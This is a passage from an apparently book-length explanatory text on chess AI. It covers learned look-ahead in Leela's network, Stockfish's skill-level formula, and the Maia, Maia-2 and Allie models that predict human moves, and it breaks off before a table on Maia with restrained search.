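A network that plays without a search program might still work through future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a 15-layer Leela policy network that had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. At every layer, the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can investigate what information it stores for each square at each layer.

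In the solution to one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has represented the checkmate, information on h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered version of each puzzle and copied the numbers for a single square into its calculation for the original. Copying the numbers for the third move's square (h4 in the example) reduced the first move's chances by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's own square, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

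They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. When they set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the correct move's probability fell sharply in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% with the same method on a network with random parameters.

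The first two experiments matter more because they show that the network uses the information it contains. But the puzzles were far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Many involved sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives as a search does.

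*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela's network considers several lines of play and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that other learned preferences may override look-ahead, so a network can represent a winning continuation internally and still play a different move.

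### Unfamiliar style and familiar concepts

Chess players first noticed that AlphaZero would give up pawns or pieces early in a game for advantages that helped it only much later. In DeepMind's announcement of the full results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes how AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had studied thousands of its games, found that it kept its own pieces active and restricted the opponent's, even when this meant losing material.

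AlphaZero's sacrifices are probably a result of its training. Stockfish's handwritten formula gave every piece a value, so it rated a sacrifice as bad unless the search found enough compensation. AlphaZero learned to estimate the result of the game directly, so a missing pawn lowers its estimate only if similar positions tended to score worse in training.

Some of the praise for AlphaZero made its play sound human. Garry Kasparov said that its dynamic style resembled his own, and Sadler saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in its play. They were comparing it with earlier engines and with the best human players. A program whose style resembles a world champion's can still be useless for predicting the moves of a player rated 1500.

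AlphaZero also rediscovered a good deal of human chess knowledge by itself. During training it found and frequently played the twelve most common openings in a large database of human games.

McGrath and colleagues, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The concepts were the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 simpler ones, such as forks and pins. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula to calculate it from the numbers in one layer of the network, using positions from 100,000 games in a database. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the network's training.

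Many of the concepts were easier to calculate from the network's internal numbers than from the raw position, so the network had already done part of the calculation. Random targets served as a control to check that the formulas were not simply fitting noise. The order of learning also looked familiar to chess players: early in training, material explained most of the network's evaluation of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

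These formulas did not recover the concepts perfectly, and they show only correlation. King safety, for example, may be easy to calculate from a layer even if the network does not use it to choose a move. Such a study also tests only the human concepts chosen for it, so it will miss any ideas that people have never had.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. It also extracted new concepts from the network, keeping only those that another program could learn. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts and became better at solving such positions. The study also found that the grandmasters and AlphaZero play with different purposes. AlphaZero, like Stockfish, assumes that both sides will play optimally.

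## Engines made weaker on purpose

Most people who want a game against a computer need an opponent they can sometimes beat. Chess sites and engine developers therefore offer weakened versions of strong engines. Lichess's "Play with the computer" feature has eight levels, all based on Stockfish.

### Ways to weaken an engine

The most common method is to limit the search. An engine that searches only three half-moves ahead will find most short threats but miss a quiet plan that wins a piece five half-moves later. A time limit has a similar effect, but the engine then plays better on a faster computer. Limiting the number of positions it examines avoids this problem.

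Another method leaves the engine's evaluation of moves unchanged but adds random error when it selects one, so that it sometimes plays its second- or fourth-ranked move instead of its first. Stockfish's own settings for weaker play combine this with a shallow search.

A third method works for networks trained by self-play, such as Leela's. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training, and any early checkpoint can serve as a weaker opponent.

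### Stockfish's strength settings

Stockfish has a setting called Skill Level, which runs from 0 to 20, with 20 meaning full strength. A second setting, UCI_Elo, accepts a rating from 1320 to 3190 and converts it to a skill level. Stockfish's code uses a fitted curve for this:

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.3114, where e = (rating − 1320)/1870.

A rating of 1500 gives e = 0.096 and a level of 1.49. The program keeps the result between 0 and 19.

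According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program finds at least four candidate moves and picks one when its search reaches a depth of 1 plus the level, rounded down to a whole number. At the 1500 setting, that depth is two half-moves. The program may keep searching until time runs out, but it doesn't change its choice. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess language models, describes Stockfish at level 0 as still able to "see" deeply. This contradicts the code, in which the program at level 0 picks its move at depth 1.

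To make the choice, Stockfish gives each candidate an adjusted score and plays the move with the highest:

adjusted score = s + (w × (b − s) + d × r)/128.

Here s is the move's score and b is the best candidate's score. The weakness, w, is 120 minus twice the level, or 117 at the 1500 setting. The spread, d, is the gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn. For each move, the program draws a new random whole number r, from 0 to just below w.

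In the position from the Lichess sample game, White could take a pawn with 5.Bxb5 or retreat with 5.Bb3. Suppose the shallow search gives those two moves the scores quoted earlier, and that the other two candidates are also retreats. With one set of random numbers, the calculation in hundredths of a pawn is:

| Move | Score | Fixed bonus | r | Random bonus | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
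| 5.Bxb5 | 118 | 0 | 30 | 23 | 141 |
| 5.Bb3 | 21 | 89 | 82 | 64 | 174 |
| 5.Be2 | 15 | 94 | 55 | 43 | 152 |
| 5.Bd3 | 8 | 101 | 9 | 7 | 116 |

Stockfish retreats with 5.Bb3. The fixed bonus has cancelled about 91% of each move's disadvantage, so the choice of move depends mostly on chance. Over many random draws, Stockfish would take the pawn about 35% of the time and play each of the retreats a little over 20% of the time.

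Suppose the opponent has just captured a rook. One move recaptures it, and the next three candidates are each five pawns, or 500 points, worse. The fixed bonus reduces that gap to 43 points, and the random bonus can be as high as 91, so Stockfish would fail to recapture about 30% of the time.

The formula rules out the very worst moves. At the 1500 setting, the program cannot choose a move rated more than about 10.5 pawns below the best candidate. The limit is about 3.5 pawns at level 10 and 1.8 at level 19. The formula was still in use in July 2026, when Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) recorded a fix for a crash that the formula could cause in some endgames.

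### What the rating on the setting means

Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish developer, added the UCI_Elo setting in 2019 and calibrated it using only games between engines. He fixed the rating of one opponent, Goldfish, at 2000, roughly its rating on a CCRL list. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), Stockfish's ratings in that tournament were close to the Elo values it was set to, but he called the link to CCRL's ratings "a bit weak". Two of the engines were 200 points apart in his tournament and 300 points apart on CCRL's list.

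The current version uses games against an engine called Stash to approximate CCRL's blitz scale. A user who enters 1500 therefore gets a program meant to perform like an engine rated 1500 on that scale. A person's 1500 rating on Lichess comes from a different pool of players, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable.

The steps between skill levels are also uneven. *Mixture of Masters* gives approximate ratings of 1320 for level 0, 1468 for level 1, 2204 for level 5 and at least 3200 for level 20. The first five steps therefore add nearly 900 points, and the other fifteen add roughly 1,000 or more.

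Even among engines, the labels can fail under other conditions. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, gave Stockfish 15.1 just 10 milliseconds per move and matched three of its settings against each other:

| Match | Games | Stronger setting's score | Elo gap implied by the score | Gap between the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
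| 2000 against 1350 | 200 | 100% | too large to measure | 650 |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 93.8% | 470 | 500 |
| 2500 against 1350 | 400 | 93.9% | 474 | 1,150 |

The 2500 setting easily beat the 2000 setting but did worse than the 2000 setting against the weakest one, losing 18 games by checkmate. No single set of ratings can fit all three results. Flick and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that random move choice may matter more in long games, and the 2500 setting's games against the weakest one averaged 116 half-moves, compared with 74 for the 2000 setting.

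### Why the mistakes look wrong

Stockfish's formula is based only on how much a move loses, not on how easy the loss is to see. If failing to recapture a rook and overlooking a deep combination both lose the equivalent of five pawns, the formula treats the two errors alike. A person rated 1500 will recapture the rook almost every time but may well miss the combination.

In a quiet position, the four candidate moves that a weakened Stockfish chooses from may all be within a few hundredths of a pawn of each other, so whichever it picks is nearly perfect. A beginner might choose a move that an engine would rank fifteenth, but Stockfish cannot do this unless its shallow search badly overrates that move. It therefore plays a run of excellent moves interrupted by an absurd one.

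*Neural Networks for Chess* also reports that engines weakened to its author's level often played very unnaturally. In one example, White's bishop obviously has to move to b3. A program with a two-pawn handicap would look for a move about two pawns worse than the best one, so it would leave the bishop where it was, which even a very weak player would not do. Another program, Fritz, often gave up a piece early and then played "like a grandmaster".

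Beginners' mistakes follow more of a pattern than those of a weakened Stockfish. *Neural Networks for Chess* mentions overlooked pins, missed combinations and misjudged positions. A player who has not learned to look for pins will miss them in game after game. Stockfish draws new random numbers on every move, so it has no lasting weakness of that kind.

Different people also make the same mistakes. In an example from Maia Chess, White could have captured a pawn with bxa6 and opened lines for a decisive attack. White instead played b6, which attacks the queen but loses most of the advantage. The Maia models for players rated 1100 to 1400 predicted this mistake, while those for 1500 and above predicted the capture. Attacking the queen is tempting, and adding randomness to an engine's moves cannot reproduce that temptation.

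### How often weakened engines match people

In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether weakened engines choose the moves that weaker players choose. They took nine sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for every 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. On these they ran 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, and eight checkpoints of Leela. An engine that played like people rated 1100 should match those players' moves most often, and match other players' moves less often the further their ratings are from 1100.

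None of the Stockfish versions did this. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version matched more moves as the players' ratings rose. At depth 15, Stockfish matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The table gives the best result for some of the versions McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested. Leela's labels are on its own internal scale.

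| Program | Best match rate | Players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

For players at almost every level, the Stockfish version that best predicted their moves was one of the strongest. Many positions have one obvious good move, such as a recapture, which weak players also find, and a stronger engine gets more of these right. A shallower search introduces errors, but they are seldom the errors that weak players make. Prediction accuracy did not always rise with strength. Depth 1 predicted moves better than depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate despite playing at quite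 different strengths.

Leela's early checkpoints matched the weakest players' moves slightly more often than those of stronger players, but their match rates were low. Match rates barely changed with the players' ratings. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Early checkpoints also played very differently from later ones. Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 chose the same move in only 28% of positions. The mistakes of a network still learning from self-play need not resemble those of a person learning chess.

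More recently, Marcus (2026) reports in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* that a Stockfish limited to the player's rating picks the same move as the human in only 24–40% of positions, compared with over 57% for the best human-like models on blitz games. Marcus has a commercial interest in this comparison because his own rival bot plays the training games on his product, Chessbook.

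There are also technical reasons for caution if he used the UCI_Elo setting. He would have been matching Lichess ratings with labels meant for engines. The setting also picks moves partly at random, which lowers agreement even for a program with perfectly human habits, as in the earlier example of a position with six possible errors. The 2020 test of depth limits added no random error to Stockfish's choices, so it avoids this second problem.

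### Equal strength and similar play

Players with the same rating can make very different mistakes. Against the same opponents, one player might lose half their games by missing pins, and another might lose half by leaving a rook hanging every thirtieth move. Knowing how one of them plays would not help much in predicting the other's next mistake.

The 2020 results support this argument, although the study did not first match each engine's strength to a group of players. If one of the depth limits gives Stockfish the strength of a player rated 1100, that version still matches the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100, so equal strength does not guarantee similar play. The tests covered only depth limits and early checkpoints, and therefore do not show that every weakened engine plays unlike a person.

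Engine programmers have tried to design better handicaps that avoid the crudest errors, partly because they want more interesting sparring partners. In *skill levels*, brtzsnr, who wrote the engine Zurichess, proposed reducing the search depth for some moves by a random amount. The engine should then still find obvious tactics but overlook deeper ones, which is closer to how people go wrong. He also considered switching off parts of the engine's knowledge, such as king safety, but thought it would be complicated to work out which combination suited each level.

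*Scoring root moves with randomness*, by lithander, describes how the developer of another engine, Leorik, kept the full search depth and added a random bonus to each available move. With a maximum bonus of one pawn, the engine could never choose a move it considered more than a pawn worse than the best. That would prevent it from ignoring the loss of a rook, but its smaller errors would still be random. The 2020 study tested neither idea.

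To go further, a programmer would need to know how often players at each rating miss a pin, a long diagonal or a quiet defensive move, and in which positions. Recorded games contain that information, but a handicap adjusted to fit them closely would in effect be a model of human play. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) combined the two approaches by starting with a model that already predicted human moves and adding Stockfish's scores to it. The scores improved its predictions mainly for players above 2800, but Carlson supplied few scores for players below that level, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would help predict a beginner's moves.

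## Maia and Maia-2: learning the moves of players at each rating

In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the type of network Leela Chess Zero uses on games between people instead of self-play games, and removed the search. Their program, Maia, plays the move its policy rates most probable, and that policy has learned to favour the moves people chose, including their mistakes. Maia-2, from 2024, covers all ratings with one network. In 2026, Monroe and colleagues introduced Maia-3, which has superseded both.

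### Nine networks for nine rating bands

Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games, played from 2017 to 2019, in which both players' ratings fell in its band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games and any moves made after either player had less than 30 seconds left. This was a lot of data for one network, since Leela needs about as many self-play games to get from random moves to superhuman play.

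Training uses AlphaZero's loss, except that the policy's target is the human's move, with a probability of 1, so the policy term becomes −log p(human's move). If the network gives that move a probability of 0.3, the term is 1.20, and raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the term to 0.69. The value is trained on the results of the same games, so it estimates how often people at that level win from a position.

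Maia's networks are small. Each has six blocks of two layers, and each layer recalculates 64 numbers for every square from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. A network with 24 blocks and 320 numbers per square was only slightly more accurate and needed far more computing power. Maia's input is the current position and the 12 half-moves before it. Including these moves raised accuracy by about three percentage points, perhaps because they show what a player is trying to do.

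For testing, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same nine sets of positions on which the weakened engines had done badly. These came from December 2019, a month they had kept out of the training data, with the usual filters for openings and low clocks. The table shows where five of the networks did best:

| Network | Best accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
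| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Maia's lowest accuracy, 46%, came from using Maia 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100. That equals the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version at any level.

### Why the peak matters

Each network predicts moves best for players near the rating it learned from, and less well for players rated higher or lower. This pattern is more informative about human play than the accuracy itself, because it suggests that weak and strong players differ in more than how often they blunder at random. If that were the only difference, the best prediction for both would be the same good move. Networks trained on different bands would then make the same predictions, and all of them would be most accurate for the strongest players, who make the fewest random errors. According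 to Maia Chess, the team had thought the networks might all behave alike and was surprised by the result.

In the earlier example of six equally common errors, 40% of players found the best move. If 80% of stronger players find it, the best move is the right prediction for both groups. But if 45% of the weaker players make the same tempting error and 40% still find the best move, a network trained on the weaker players will predict the error and be right 45% of the time. A network trained on the stronger players will predict the best move and be right about the weaker players only 40% of the time.

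Something like the second case must be common in real games. For players rated 1100, Maia 1100 predicted the move correctly more than 50% of the time and Maia 1900 only 46%. The difference can come only from positions where the two networks predict different moves. They agreed in 65% of positions, so most predictions do not depend on the level. Networks trained 200 points apart agreed in 77–79% of positions, while no Maia network agreed with any version of Stockfish or Leela more than 63% of the time.

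The peaks are broad, and most lie one or two rating bands above the training ratings. Stronger players' moves are probably easier to predict, since good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, and this would shift each network's peak towards higher ratings.

Some very bad moves are predictable too. Maia Chess reports that when players made terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it for free, Maia predicted the exact move about 25% of the time. In a position with 35 legal moves, a random guess would be right less than 3% of the time. Some of the blunders Maia missed may have had causes that can't be inferred from a player's rating.

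### Why search made the predictions worse

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also ran ten simulations of AlphaZero's tree search before each prediction. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference.

Search may make the program worse at predicting human moves because it favors better moves over common errors. Suppose that 60% of players at some level make a tempting error and the other 40% find the best move. The policy has learned these percentages exactly. The network gives the position a value of −0.4 for the player after the error and +0.2 after the best move. The first simulation tries the error, because the policy gives it the higher probability. If AlphaZero's selection rule chooses the moves after that, with c = 1 and an average value of 0 for an untried move, the error gets two of the ten simulations and the best move gets eight. The program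 now predicts the best move, so its accuracy in this position drops from 60% to 40%.

Engines use search to correct mistakes, but Maia is supposed to predict the mistakes human players make, so this correction makes its predictions less accurate. However, Tang and colleagues mention later work in which search improved the predictions when it had to stay close to the human policy.

### The bots' ratings on Lichess

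Three of the networks, maia1, maia5 and maia9, play on Lichess as bots. They were trained on games by players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900, respectively. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the level it was trained on. Because Maia 1100 always plays the most common move, they compare it to a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

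The ratings of the two weaker bots support this. On Lichess, *maia1* is rated 1454 in rapid and has been rated 1459 in blitz and 1605 in classical. *maia5* is rated 1662 in rapid and 1657 in bullet. These ratings change as the bots keep playing.

The strongest bot, *maia9*, is an exception. Its Lichess page shows a blitz rating of 1611, and a later Lichess figure is 1686, both well below the 1900 level it was trained on. The training levels of maia1 and maia9 are 800 points apart, but their blitz ratings are only about 150 to 230 points apart. A network can therefore predict the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players at any other level and still have a much lower rating itself.

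Part of the shortfall may come from mixing rating pools. Tang and colleagues point out that a player rated 1800 in rapid on Lichess is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, and that Maia's training data included both. Some of the players rated 1900 in that data would have had lower ratings in blitz. But the data for the weaker bots had the same mixture, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Stronger players may also depend more on calculating ahead, which a network without search can do only to a limited extent.

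### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder. They used games with Stockfish evaluations, again leaving out fast games and moves made with little time left. As before, they defined a blunder as a move that lowered the player's chance of winning by 10 points. The training set had 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

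Each type of model had two versions. One received only the board, and the other also received information available to a spectator: the players' ratings, the percentage of time each had left and the engine's evaluation of the position.

| Model | Board only | Board and other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many simple decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
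| Network similar to AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest learned from only 3 million moves, which may partly explain why it did worse. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried the move-predicting networks on this task, but the specialized networks did far better.

An accuracy of 71.7% would be less impressive in a real game, where blunders are much rarer than in the test set. If one move in ten were a blunder and the network were equally accurate on both kinds of move, it would give 72 correct warnings and 255 false ones in every 1,000 moves. Only about 22% of its warnings would come before a blunder.

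Predicting the behaviour of a group was easier. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, almost all from the beginnings and ends of games, the networks predicted whether over 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. The best network was correct 76.9% of the time on a balanced test set. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise.

### Hard positions and weak players

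Including the players' ratings, the clock times and the evaluation as inputs improved the best blunder-predicting network by only four percentage points, so most of its success came from the board position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) had already found, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, that a position's difficulty predicts errors better than the player's skill does.

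"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. It could therefore define a blunder as any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, without relying on an engine's evaluation or a cutoff for how bad a move must be. Most of the analysis used amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server in which each player had three minutes.

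To measure difficulty, they divided the number of legal moves that are blunders by the total number of legal moves. They call this ratio the blunder potential, β, and it is the chance that a random move would be a blunder. People do much better than that, and a simple formula roughly describes how much better:

blunder rate = β/(c − (c − 1)β).

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for a second set of games by top tournament players. If 12 of 20 legal moves are blunders, β is 0.6 and the formula gives the amateurs a blunder rate of 9%. If 16 are blunders, β is 0.8 and the rate rises to 21% for the amateurs, but would still be under 4% for the top players.

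In the amateur games, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential outweighed 600 rating points. Players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 who faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Anderson and colleagues then trained models to predict blunders from different kinds of information, on a set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
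| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything together | 75% |

A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200 because small differences add up over the dozens of moves in a game. Suppose one player blunders on 3% of moves and another on 6%. Both play most moves without a blunder, but over 40 moves the first will make about 1.2 blunders and the second about 2.4, which is enough of a difference to decide many games.

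Anderson and colleagues found that ratings were more informative when they compared different players in the same position. For 25 positions with over 500 recorded blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with an average accuracy of 62%. Maia's task is similar because it predicts how players at different levels will respond to a given position.

Higher-rated players did not always blunder less. In several common positions, the blunder rate was about the same at every rating, and in some it rose with rating. Where it rose, the players had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain by giving up the win on purpose.

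### Maia-2: one network for every rating

Maia's nine networks were trained separately, so neighbouring ones can disagree for no good reason. A Lichess user tested them and found positions where a lower-rated network chose the correct move but higher-rated ones missed it. A teaching tool based on these networks might give a learner the impression that players lose an ability as they improve and regain it a hundred rating points later.

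Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one that receives the ratings of both players. Each rating band has its own list of 128 numbers, which the network learns during training. Moving from 1100 to 1200 can therefore have quite a different effect from moving from 1800 to 1900.

The network first processes the board alone, producing eight maps of 64 numbers each. Training determines what each map represents. One might indicate pieces under attack, for example, and another the squares around a king. The network then uses attention, a method of mixing information according to its relevance. For each map, it calculates two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies a query by a key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Maps with higher scores get more weight in the mixture.

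Maia-2 adds numbers that depend on the two ratings to every query, so the same board can produce a different mixture for different players. Suppose two maps each score 1 at a low rating, which gives them equal weight. If a higher rating raises the second score to 2, the weights become e/(e + e²) = 0.27 and e²/(e + e²) = 0.73. When Tang and colleagues removed this mechanism and attached the ratings to the board information instead, average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

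Maia-2 learned from 169 million rapid games, including extra examples of games between players of very different ratings. Its input is the current position without the preceding moves. Besides the move and the result, it learned to predict details such as which moves are legal and which piece the player will move. It has 23.3 million parameters, compared with about 92 million in the nine Maia networks combined.

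Tang and colleagues tested Maia-2 on games from December 2019:

| Players' ratings | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600–1999 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of the three groups | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

"Maia-2: A Unified Model for Human-AI Alignment in Chess" reports a gain of almost two percentage points in predicting human moves. Maia-2 averaged 53.25%, and Maia 1500, the best single Maia network, averaged 51.39%. But a user of the original Maia would choose a network to suit the player. The best of the three networks in each rating group averages 52.43%, which reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. In the top group, its lead is about 55 moves out of 8,181 positions.

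The share of the gain that comes from the new design also depends on the comparison. A version of Maia-2 limited to the original Maia's data averaged 52.74%. Using Maia 1500 as the baseline, Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the gain to the design and the rest to the additional data. The design's share is about 38% if the baseline is the best network in each row.

Maia-2 improved on Maia in the probabilities it assigns to moves, as well as in its top choices. In a separate test, its perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the three Maia networks. Tang and colleagues also randomly assigned people on Lichess to play one of the two models. Players asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games with Maia-2 and 40.3% of games with Maia, so they seem to have enjoyed the two about equally.

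### Coherence across ratings

Maia-2's larger advantage is coherence, meaning that its predictions change smoothly as the rating rises. Tang and colleagues measured this in two ways on a sample of 100,000 positions. They call a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability it assigns to the correct move increases with every step up in rating. They call it transitional if the model predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the correct move at every higher rating.

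| Measure | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic positions | 1% | 27% |
| Transitional positions | about 17% | about 22% |

One example is a puzzle with a checkmate in one move and a difficulty rating of 1500. Maia-2 gives the correct move a probability of 0.22 for players rated 1100, rising steadily to 0.45 for players rated 1900. The move becomes its top prediction at 1500 and remains so at higher ratings, so the position is both monotonic and transitional. In the original set of models, Maia 1100 finds the checkmate but Maia 1700 misses it.

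However, if Maia-2 always plays its most probable move, this gradual improvement becomes a sudden jump at 1500. It never gives checkmate when set to 1100 and always does when set to 1900. Choosing moves at random according to their predicted probabilities (sampling at temperature 1) would keep the improvement gradual.

Changing a player's rating altered Maia-2's top prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. Its predicted moves also contained fewer blunders as the player's rating rose. To see how the rating affects the network internally, Tang and colleagues used the method that had revealed human concepts in AlphaZero. They could recover Stockfish's overall evaluation from the attention layers' outputs more accurately at higher ratings. They could recover simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the queen, about equally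 well at every rating.

Monotonicity is hard for separately trained networks to achieve, because small accidental differences between networks for neighbouring ratings can break the sequence even if all nine are close to the truth. Maia-2 removes that source of variation by using one set of parameters for every rating. Its higher score therefore does not prove that it describes improvement more accurately in each position, since its predictions can change smoothly with rating and still be wrong.

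A perfect model would not score 100% either, because in the positions where Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players blundered more often, the probability of a correct move should fall as the rating rises. Tang and colleagues therefore designed Maia-2 to encourage coherence without enforcing it, so that it could learn such exceptions from the data.

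## Allie: imitating strong players takes some search

Giving a model a strong player's rating as input does not make it as strong as that player. Allie, the human-like model from Zhang and colleagues, receives both players' ratings, much as Maia-2 does. When it chose moves from its policy alone, it played about as well as Lichess players rated 1100, with a performance rating of 1134. Against players rated 2500, its performance rating was only 2136, equivalent to scoring about 11 points in 100 games. A small amount of search closed that gap without making Allie worse at predicting human moves.

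### Why prediction alone falls short

Maia 1900's Lichess ratings showed the same weakness. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the only exception is bullet, where people have little time to calculate. In Go, programs that learned from the games of top experts reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers.

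Sampling may be one cause, because Allie's ordinary version draws its moves at temperature 1 and so occasionally plays a move to which it assigns a very low probability. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "greedy" version, which imitated a 2500-rated player against every opponent and always played its most probable move. It performed at 2260 against players rated 2500, so removing the randomness recovered 124 of the 364 missing points.

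Much of the rest probably comes from calculation. Suppose two positions look alike to a network, but a sacrifice wins in one and loses in the other. Strong players work out the difference and sacrifice only when it wins. A network that cannot tell the positions apart learns that strong players sacrifice half the time. That is the best prediction it can make, but a program that uses it to choose moves will go wrong in half of these positions. Looking a few moves ahead could distinguish them.

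### Search that stays close to human choices

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved the same networks' predictions when it relied more heavily on the human policy.

Let τ be the human policy, Q(a) the value that the search finds for move a, and π the policy that the program will finally use. The program looks for the π that maximizes

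Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the program's move. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to moves that people seldom play. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play, and this penalty gives KL-regularized search its name.

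At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. That requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every move, which rearranges to

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of players choose a move worth 0 and 30% choose a move worth 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the second move's weight is 0.3 × e, or 0.82, against 0.7 for the first, so its probability is 0.82/1.52 = 0.54. Other values of λ give very different mixtures:

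| λ | Probability of the better move | Expected value | Divergence from the human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.11 |

The formula multiplies human probabilities, so a good move that few people consider stays unlikely. If only one player in a thousand would consider the better move, λ = 0.5 raises its probability from 0.1% to just under 0.3%. The program gets better at choosing among moves that people already consider, and it rarely plays one that would astonish them.

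AlphaZero's tree search does something similar without calculating this formula. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the share of simulations each move receives approximates the solution to a problem of this kind, with λ roughly equal to c/√N. Here N is the number of simulations and c is the exploration constant in AlphaZero's selection rule. A programmer can therefore keep the search closer to human play by raising c.

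The match is not exact, because the tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from τ to π. With the numbers above, measuring it that way gives the better move a probability of 0.55 at λ = 0.5 and 0.87 at λ = 0.1. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical in their experiments.

### Maia with a restrained search

Jacob and colleagues gave three Maia networks 50 simulations per move and varied c. Each network predicted the moves of players in its own rating band. They also had Maia 1900 play 1,000 games at each setting against a copy of itself without search, both sampling at temperature 1:

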